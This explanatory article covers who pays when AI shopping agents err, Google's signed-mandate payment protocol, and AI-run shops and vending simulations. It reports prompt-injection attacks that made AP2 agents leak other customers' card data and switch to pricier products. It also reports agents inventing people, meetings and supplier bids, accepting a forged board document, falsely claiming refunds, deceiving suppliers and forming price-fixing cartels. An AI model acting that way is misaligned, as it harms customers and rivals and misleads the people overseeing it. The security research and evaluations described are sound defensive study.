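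She therefore needs a court or regulator to find that an AI agent is neither. Backbase's *AI in banking*, from a company that sells banking software, calls the status of AI agents "the open question" under Regulation E. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. The text of the exception favours the bank, but the consumer has a respectable argument. The exception assumes that she chose a person she could judge and pursue for the money, whereas an AI agent has no money and its provider's terms probably disclaim responsibility.

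She is better protected if a criminal hacks the agent's provider, steals her login and buys the ticket, because she didn't give the criminal her card or password. According to the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, and a bank can't use a consumer's negligence to increase her liability. The legal limits on liability still apply to a customer who writes her PIN on her card.

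A purchase caused by prompt injection is hard to classify as authorized or unauthorized. If a hidden instruction on a travel site makes a user's agent buy a ticket, the agent she chose placed the order, but a stranger decided what it would buy. The bank can argue that she gave the agent access, while she can argue that the purchase was fraudulent. Neither Regulation Z nor Regulation E was written with prompt injection in mind, and it may take a lawsuit to decide who pays.

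#### What the airline and the bank can prove

If her bank does refund her, it may be able to pass the loss on. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a card issuer usually pays the customer first and can then recover the money from the seller's bank, and ultimately from the seller, through a chargeback. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence that the customer authorised the payment and that someone properly checked her identity.

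An airline may have trouble proving that a customer approved a purchase made by her AI agent. It knows that somebody entered the right card number and name, but neither the airline nor her bank can see her instruction to hold the flight. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper allowed. The AI provider is likely to have the best record, since it can store the conversation. A digitally signed record of what the user allowed, called a mandate, could be shared with the bank and the airline.

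Without such proof, Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to use their existing fraud controls, including bot-detection software, to block purchases by AI agents. This is one reason some sellers might refuse agents whose customers are willing to pay. If a seller earns only a few dollars on each sale, a few chargebacks can wipe out the profit on many sales.

After a chargeback, the airline could still claim the price under contract law. It would rarely sue over $400, but it could cancel the ticket or close her account.

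### How the UK and the EU differ

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. UK rules are similar. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The woman starts in a better position under these rules than in the United States, because she can say she never consented and the bank has to show that she did.

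European law also requires a form of confirmation for many online payments. The bank must check the payer's identity using two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must tie the approval to the specific amount and recipient. If her bank had asked her to approve $400 for the airline, she could have noticed the mistake. But the law allows exceptions, including for small payments and recipients the customer has marked as trusted, so she might not have received a request.

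The law's protection is limited, because a customer and her bank can agree on how she gives consent. A bank could write terms under which an instruction from her AI agent counts as her own. Gross negligence can also make a customer liable for the whole loss, and the bank might argue that she was grossly negligent in giving the agent her login details. In the UK, a credit card company shares the seller's liability for many purchases over £100, but only if the seller broke the contract or misled the customer. This wouldn't help her, since the airline did neither.

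### Terms that make the customer responsible

US banks have begun to set their own rules for these disputes, and in October 2026 several of the largest first tried to keep outside AI agents away from their customers' money. Citi does not let them log in to accounts or make transactions in its digital banking services, though customers can give some other services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until it had built its own protections, citing a risk of "rogue agents". Bank of America restricted them while it worked out who was liable for payments that an AI authorises. Albu took these positions from the *Financial Times*, an interview and an earnings call. In the same month, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) described a common policy that let outside agents see customer accounts but not move money on their own.

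In November, Citi changed its terms so that customers who give outside AI tools access to their accounts are responsible for what those tools do. If hackers compromise the tool or it leaks the customer's login, the customer is also responsible for what the hackers do. PNC and Citizens adopted similar positions, following JPMorgan and Bank of America. The banks said they would not reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. This account comes from *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch.

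Customers can use Citi's own AI agents without accepting the extra liability. This exception is defensible because Citi can test and monitor its own software but not other companies'. It also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's makes fewer mistakes.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. According to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The customer is also responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may block certain tools. Unlike Citi, Wells Fargo did not announce an exception for its own software. A customer who lets someone else use an account is responsible for what that person does, including through the bank's own AI tools.

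An earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already treated everything a human representative did as authorised by the customer, even actions the customer "did not want or intend". It made the customer solely responsible unless the law prohibited this. It also sent most disputes to private arbitration and ruled out class actions. Under terms like these, a customer who lost $400 to an AI agent would have little reason to spend much on a legal fight, and courts would have fewer chances to settle the law.

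Wells Fargo also promises that customers won't be held responsible for unauthorised card transactions that they report promptly. This promise is consistent with the AI terms if every request by an AI agent counts as the customer's own, because then no such request is unauthorised. But the promise would then give much less protection to customers who use an agent.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E rests, voids any contract term in which a consumer gives up rights under the Act. If a customer's own AI agent makes a mistake, the bank's new terms may do little more than restate the exception for people the customer gave access to. But the terms appear to go further than the Act allows when hackers steal the money, so a customer should still file a claim for such a theft, whatever the terms say.

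### The banks' reasons and the official response

A group of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology could outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). An agent may also receive far more access than its task needs. Buying a pair of shoes takes one payment of a fixed amount, but a bank login may let the agent see every account and transfer the user's savings. Bank of America was also working with AI providers to avoid cases in which customers couldn't trace money that an agent had moved.

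Banks also have a strong financial reason to keep these agents out, because a customer's agent could move idle cash into an account that pays more. A report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, summarised by Albu, put the average interest rate on US checking accounts at 0.1%, while the alternatives paid between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together held $1.6 trillion in deposits that paid no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

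The security concerns may still be valid, but this is a reason to look closely at remedies that also protect the banks' deposits. Requiring customers to approve each transfer in the bank's app would address much of the risk from mistaken payments while still letting an AI agent suggest a better savings account. A complete ban on transfers by outside agents would also protect the banks' deposits.

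According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the access restrictions in October, although officials thought the law might need clarifying. By December, attention had moved to who bears the losses. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining banks' liability terms. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts.

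These inquiries are not findings that anyone broke the law. They are worth having even if they lead to no penalties, because they could produce a clear interpretation of "authorised", which arbitration rarely will. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

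### Making the AI provider pay

PYMNTS reported that a New York enforcement attorney, speaking at a banking conference in November, proposed that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There's a good case for this, because the provider decides when the agent asks for confirmation, can see failures across millions of users, and can fix them for everyone. A user can do little except choose another agent or stop using one.

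Providers have mostly tried to make users bear the loss. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and included clauses under which users would cover claims against the company. Courts may refuse to enforce such terms if they are hidden or grossly unfair, but a user would have to sue to find out whether a court would do so.

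The main objection to making providers pay for unapproved purchases is that users would have less reason to be careful, and some would lie. A traveller who regrets buying a ticket could claim she had only asked the agent to hold it. The provider's record of the conversation would expose many false claims, but it wouldn't settle a dispute over an ambiguous instruction such as "sort out my flight". Providers might also protect themselves by asking for confirmation at every step, which would lead people to approve without reading. Both problems would be smaller if the provider had to pay only when the agent skipped a required confirmation or departed from a clear instruction.

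American Express voluntarily protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, and is the only credit card provider that does, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). The protection applies to AI agents registered with the company, which must pass a check and receive their own payment credentials, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. If the woman's agent was registered, she might get her $400 back without proving that the purchase was unauthorised. If it was unregistered and used her ordinary saved card, she would probably still have to argue about Regulation Z.

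## Spending limits and signed permissions: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In the dispute over the $400 flight, neither the airline nor the bank could see what the traveller had asked her AI agent to do. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to make such instructions visible. The user approves a signed permission stating what the agent may buy and for how much, and the shop and the payment companies check it before any money moves.

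Google announced AP2 on September 16, 2025, with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Adoption seems to be at an early stage. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment for their security analysis of the protocol, *Beyond the Mandate*, and had to build their own.

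AP2 also applies only where both the shop and the agent's platform support it, according to *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard for online orders. An agent that signs in to an ordinary shop and pays with a saved card bypasses AP2.

### Who signs and who checks

AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer approved exactly this text. If someone later changes $100 to $1,000, the check fails.

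The signed permissions are called mandates, and each purchase needs two. The shop checks the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider (the wallet or other service that holds the user's card), the card network and the shop's payment processor all check the payment mandate, which covers the money. Both mandates carry the same short code computed from the order's contents, so nobody can use an approval for one order to pay for another.

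The AI agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids running this screen with a language model. The shop and the payment companies must also run their checks in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

When the user is present, the agent first fills a cart, and the shop signs the resulting order. The trusted surface shows the order and the payment to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token, a code that lets the shop collect payment for this order. The agent then gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop checks the mandate against the order it signed, its processor takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts for the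 order and the payment.

If the user will be away, they approve "open" mandates before there is an order. These mandates contain limits and the public key of the only agent that may use them. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The shop and the payment companies receive both the open and closed mandates and check the order against the limits.

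| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One finished order and its price | Limits on a future order |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user, or the agent's provider for the user | The AI agent |
| What the shop checks | The order is the one the user approved | The shop and the goods are within the limits |
| What the payment companies check | The payment belongs to the approved order | The same, and the amount, payee and date are within any limits |

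AP2 allows two ways to sign a user's approval. An outside issuer can give the user a digital credential, which the trusted surface uses to sign, or the agent's provider can sign with its own key after the user taps "approve". The second is simpler to set up but gives weaker evidence, because if the traveller said that she never approved the ticket, the main proof against her would come from a company with its own reasons to avoid blame.

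### A pair of shoes for at most $200

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes data for a sample purchase. The user wants one pair of SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold sneakers, women's size 9, from a particular shop. The agent has to state back to the user what it thinks she wants, and she confirms that it may buy the sneakers in her absence.

The open checkout mandate lists one acceptable product, a quantity of one and one permitted shop. The open payment mandate sets a maximum of $200, names the same shop as the only payee and ties the payment to the checkout mandate. Both expire after an hour.

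The agent finds the shoes for $199. The shop signs an order listing the price, standard shipping and a 30-day return policy. The agent signs the closed mandates, choosing a card ending in 4242. The credential provider confirms that $199 is within the limit, that the payee is on the list and that the right agent signed, then releases the token. The shop confirms that the order contains only the permitted shoes, then takes the payment.

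The credential provider would have refused a $210 order. If the agent had ordered two pairs, the shop would have refused, even if the total had been within the cap. If a company can't tell whether an order meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order personally.

A cap is easy to enforce here because the user wanted an exact product. The same documentation gives another instruction, to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The credential provider can enforce the $1,000, but nobody can directly check "near the main stage", because the built-in checkout limits cover only the shop and a list of acceptable items. The agent would have to list the acceptable tickets in advance, or developers would have to define a new kind of limit. Companies that don't recognise a new limit must treat it as failed, which is safe but will stop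 some good purchases.

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets users set a total budget as well as a cap on each payment. A user could allow 12 monthly payments totaling no more than $1,000, but someone would then have to keep a running total to enforce that limit.

A manipulated agent might use the one-off $200 permission twice, for two orders of one pair each. AP2 forbids this and advises developers to put the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that a language model can't override. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping orders but doesn't require them to. If the code fails and no payment company rejects the second order, the user could pay nearly $400.

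### How the rival schemes differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, mainly helps shops tell agents from unwanted bots by having agents sign their requests. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), it produces proof of what a user authorised, which helps settle a dispute but doesn't prevent the purchase. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol connects a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout and pays with a Stripe token, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, whereas AP2 is meant to work with many payment methods. Stripe also helped write the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets software pay for data or computing as it uses them. Of the agent payment protocols compared in *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Machine Payments Protocol was the most mature in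 early 2026, while AP2 had no widely adopted implementation.

### A limit that changed after the check

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a company that lowers its AI agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000. The agent had checked its authority only once, under the old limit. If it then placed a $15,000 order, relying on its earlier check, it would break the new limit.

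Reid and colleagues suggest human confirmation and a cooling-off period. Confirmation would work if the person approving the purchase knew the new limit. A cooling-off period would need the seller's consent.

AP2 solves part of this problem, because the shop and the payment companies check the limit at every purchase rather than relying on the agent's memory. But they check the limit in the signed mandate, which may differ from the company's latest policy. A $20,000 mandate would still look valid until it expired, unless the company had told its credential provider to refuse it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. A short expiry time works for an hour of shoe shopping but is less practical for an agent that buys supplies all year.

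*Provable Compliance* (2026), a company's proposal for business payments, would require a new approval for each payment. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. Logging in lets the agent review invoices but not pay them. When the agent requests a $3,800 payment, a separate system checks the current rules, reserves that amount from the monthly allowance and issues a single-use approval for that exact payment. Software can handle these steps, so nobody has to read thousands of requests, though for some bank transfers two people must approve the same details.

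This seems the right approach for companies, whose limits change as staff leave and budgets shrink. Requiring a new approval for every payment also makes it harder for a seller who was shown the old $20,000 limit to argue that the agent had apparent authority to spend $15,000.

### Free accounts and refunds

An agent can also gain powers without going over its budget. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that calls for one helper program running on an outside service. The agent signs up under four names and gets four free helpers. A spending limit would not stop this because the agent spends nothing, yet it can now do four times as much as its user intended.

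Paid services raise the same problem. In another of their examples, an agent is allowed to spend $20 to rent a computer that can only read data. The price is right, the order is valid and the provider delivers. But the login it supplies gives the agent administrator powers and lets it send data to outside systems. Every payment check passes because none covers what the login allows.

Refunds show the gap more clearly. Suppose an agent buys access to a database, and the seller later refunds the money but doesn't cancel the password. The agent can still get in. If the budget counts refunds as unspent money, the agent can use that money to buy access somewhere else. If this kept happening, it could end up with access to ten databases on a budget for one.

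Zhu and Wang propose a second check, after delivery. A separate system holds the new login where the agent can't reach it, works out what the login really allows, and lets the agent use it only if those powers fit the task. The agent never sees the password and must send each request through the system, which can cut off access later. A refund alone would not free up room for more access.

In the researchers' tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design follows its rules but not whether it would catch an unfamiliar trick. The design also depends on providers supplying reliable information about what a login can do. It refuses access when that information is missing, so an agent might be unable to use many ordinary websites. This inconvenience seems worth accepting for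 a company whose agents rent servers, because a stray administrator password can cost far more than the rent.

### Steering the agent while the signatures stay valid

Prompt injection is a serious problem for shopping agents because they have to read text that sellers write. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing it "infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to keep the damage small.

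*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of the first version of AP2, showed that planted text could change how an agent ranked products and make it leak another user's data. The test consisted of ten trials of one shopping task. Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test. They assumed that the user and wallet were honest and that the agent was trying to do its job, but that a dishonest seller controlled the product descriptions. They used Google's sample AP2 software with the small Gemini Flash-Lite models it specifies by default.

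They tested three attacks:

- The agent looked up another customer's stored payment methods in 90% of attempts.
- The agent built an order that didn't match what the user had been shown in 56%.
- The agent switched from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3%, after reading a single factual claim in a listing.

An order produced by the second or third attack could still pass every signature check. The first attack happens before an order exists, so no mandate can stop it. It exposes details such as the card brand and last four digits, which is a breach of privacy but not enough to make a payment.

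The third attack is the most worrying because the planted text contains no command. Developers can train a model to ignore commands on a product page, but a shopping agent can't ignore factual claims about products, since it needs them to choose. False claims about stock are also an old sales trick that works on people. The attack worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so training can probably help a great deal. But shoppers can't easily find out which models are resistant.

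These rates don't measure how often real shoppers would lose money. The experiment used the sample software for users who are present, so a person would still have had to approve the order, and some people would have noticed the higher price. The sample's mandates also contained no spending limits, even though AP2 supports them, so the experiment didn't test how well a limit works. It did show that a developer who starts from Google's sample may release a product without the protection that AP2's security argument depends on. The protocol itself may also have gaps. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) argues that the specification leaves some limits on payees unenforced.

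Louck and colleagues built a defence that prevents the agent from naming another customer when it looks up a card. The defence also compares the order with the listing the user saw, but doesn't try to judge whether the description is honest. It blocked the first two attacks without any false alarms. It can't block the third, because the order and the listing agree, so it requires the user to confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise.

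Users who state a budget avoid these extra questions. However, a seller can then presumably steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget without triggering a question, so a larger budget gives a dishonest seller more room to do this.

### Whether the purchase fitted the task

Even an accurate record of a payment may not show whether the user wanted it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's records show a charge, and the AI provider's records show the instruction not to buy. All three are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

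The cause is often an old permission. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that connection still allows purchases even if the current task is only a search.

AP2 would prevent this purchase if the shop insisted on a mandate, because the user never signed one. It helps less when the user did want to buy something. Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy a shirt for her nephew, who can't wear wool, and the agent drafts a mandate for a $28 wool shirt. If she approves it without checking the fabric, every later check will pass. The mandates will prove that she approved the shirt, which may make it harder for her to get a refund.

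Luitel proposes to fix this by making the task itself part of the record. The AI provider would save the user's original words and turn them into rules that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve the rules before the agent starts. A reference number for the task would accompany every request, and the shop would check the rules before accepting an order. An investigator could compare the rules with the original words to see whether the provider had translated the request badly.

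This would work well for clear prohibitions. It would be less likely to stop the agent from buying the wool shirt, because an agent that overlooks the allergy when it shops may also overlook it when it writes the rules. Saving her original words would still help her show afterwards that the provider's software made the mistake. A shared number would also reduce privacy by letting companies link a person's activity across services. Luitel would make the numbers short-lived and show them only to companies involved in the task.

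Companies also need to keep the records. AP2 lets the parties combine both mandates and both receipts in a dispute, but does not specify how long they must store them, how a customer can obtain them or who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, which Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the different companies' systems.

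### Which losses a cap bounds

A cap works best against a large, sudden loss. If the payment provider had enforced a $2,000 limit on the design firm's agent, the payment for 100 chairs would have failed, whether the cause was a software error, a hidden instruction or a thief with the agent's password. The provider can enforce a cap without understanding what went wrong, so a cap is more dependable than a model trained to ask for confirmation, which sometimes fails to ask.

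However, a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent with a $200 cap can spend $2,000 in ten payments. Separate caps for each seller also add up, so the payment company Dakota requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a new payee to an agent's permission.

Users have little protection against overcharging below the cap. Aviv and colleagues give the example of a $50 purchase with an $80 cap, where a seller could charge up to $30 more than necessary without exceeding it. One shopper may find that tolerable, but a seller that overcharged 10,000 agents by $30 each would gain $300,000, and no individual payment would look suspicious. In AP2, the shop doesn't normally see the cap, which is in the payment mandate, though an agent might reveal it. Users can reduce this loss by setting the cap close to the expected price, but more purchases will then fail.

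A spending cap also limits what an agent can pay but doesn't stop it from taking on debts. If an agent pays $20 for the first month of a one-year contract, the payment system can block the remaining 11 charges, but the seller may still have a claim for $220. Services that bill by use are riskier because a small first payment can open an account with no maximum charge. The user needs a limit at the service as well as on the card.

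An agent can cause other people losses much larger than the amount it spends. A cap of a few hundred dollars can still cover the fee for forming a company or filing a baseless lawsuit. A cap low enough to prevent these filings would also prevent most useful purchases, so an agent's access to courts and registries needs a permission separate from its budget.

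## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend and Andon Market

A signed permission works when the user can describe the purchase in advance. A shopkeeper can't, because running a shop takes hundreds of small decisions about stock, prices, suppliers and staff. Since 2025, several experiments have given AI agents a budget and a whole business to run. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems for safety, set up most of them. It has put agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café, and built a simulated vending business for comparing models.

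### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Project Vend began in 2025 with a trial of about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for paying. An AI agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces part of the agent's instructions, under which it had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

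Claudius decided what to sell and at what price. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, so it couldn't place an order with a real supplier by mistake.

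The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes, which became popular after one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

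Customers easily talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave away a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic reported that Claudius did refuse to explain how to make harmful substances.

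The facts Claudius invented would matter more to anyone who later had to establish what the shop had agreed to. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist. On March 31 it referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, a person who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected this, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service and wrote that it had signed their contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next day it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, so a court or an auditor could not have used those notes as a record of the shop's dealings.

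### Phase two: a better model and a checklist

The second phase had no clear starting date because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the set-up. By December 2025 it had run for months and spread to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report with the same title, describes the changes. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It had a customer database, a stock list showing what it had paid for each item, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment from customers before ordering. It still had no means of paying, so a person had to approve every purchase.

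Two more agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and deciding on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

Loss-making weeks became rare, but the business remained tiny. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649 so far, against a quarterly target of $15,000.

Anthropic said one of the most helpful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. It's hard to say how much the newer models contributed, because they were introduced along with the new tools, and Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of haggling.

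The AI chief executive helped little and may have done harm. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, and giveaways halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. This counts against using a second AI agent in place of human confirmation, at least when both agents run on the same model.

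Some of the new failures were legal. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with the shop paying the engineer the difference if the market price rose and collecting it if the price fell. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone.

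Human approval of purchases would not have caught either deal when it was made, because neither involved a payment yet. An agent can commit its principal by making a promise. In both cases, a colleague who happened to know the rules caught the problem.

Claudius was also bad at judging who could give it orders. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for his choice. Claudius eventually announced that a man called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the project's staff had to reverse this.

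Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further when Anthropic lent them a machine. The agent began with $1,000 and acquired a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters also got it to give its stock away. They produced a forged board document that suspended Seymour Cash's powers, and both agents accepted it. A human manager could have phoned a director to check. An AI agent needs an equivalent, such as a rule that changes to its powers count only if they come through a channel outsiders can't write to.

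### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received $100,000, a company card, internet access and the instruction to make a profit, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month. One of its founders said in Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* that the company had to do this itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs also legally employs everyone who works in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The landlord and the staff can therefore bring claims against an ordinary company, whatever Luna does, just as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot.

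Luna has wide powers within that structure. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and interviewed and hired the staff. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), it also deals with suppliers. Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Luna wrote *On Running a Real Business* 13 days after the opening, and in it distinguishes the decisions it makes alone from those it takes to a "Board".

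The shop has not made a profit. Luna predicted one within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Early mistakes included muddled work schedules and large, unnecessary orders. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate's reporter blamed the cost of running the AI model, which far exceeded the shop's revenue. The rent alone would explain most of the drop if it comes out of the same balance.

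It's also unclear how much managing Luna does. Felix, one of the clerks, felt he was more or less running the shop himself alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked for someone to remove it. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he'd ever had.

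In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, though people did much of the work. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The employee had also charged snacks to the shop's card, which a limit on Luna's own spending would not have prevented.

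Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, had similar trouble with orders. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mistakes like these cost the owner a little money and hurt nobody else.

### Price fixing in a simulated year

Real shops are slow to run, and each tests only one model at a time. Andon Labs' simulation, Vending-Bench 2, gives every model $500 and one simulated year to run the same vending business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. The simulation includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs instructs the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance.

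Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record with $5,478 until Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,018 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times as much.

Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. It also got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while buying from others too, according to Claude World. In the Arena, a version of the test in which several models run competing machines and can email each other, it got all three rivals to agree on prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

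Collusion has been common in the Arena since then. In a July 2026 round, every competitor paid $1.50 for a bottle of drink. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed (Reece, 2026). Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, but it mistakenly gives Opus 5's solo score as its result in the competition. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers.

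Andon Labs examined two other Claude models closely in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table compares the two models with others tested in 2026.

| Model | Business result | Lies to suppliers or customers | Price fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018, then a record | Yes | Organised a cartel of four |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Better than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Yes, and paid no refunds | Yes |
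| GPT-5.5 | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena | None found, and paid all refunds | Joined cartels in one test, refused in a later one |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Worse than Opus 4.7 | None found | Yes, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Worse than Opus 4.7 | Yes | Started every cartel in its Arena runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182, a new record | Yes | Yes |

In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails that tried to coordinate was more than twice as high.

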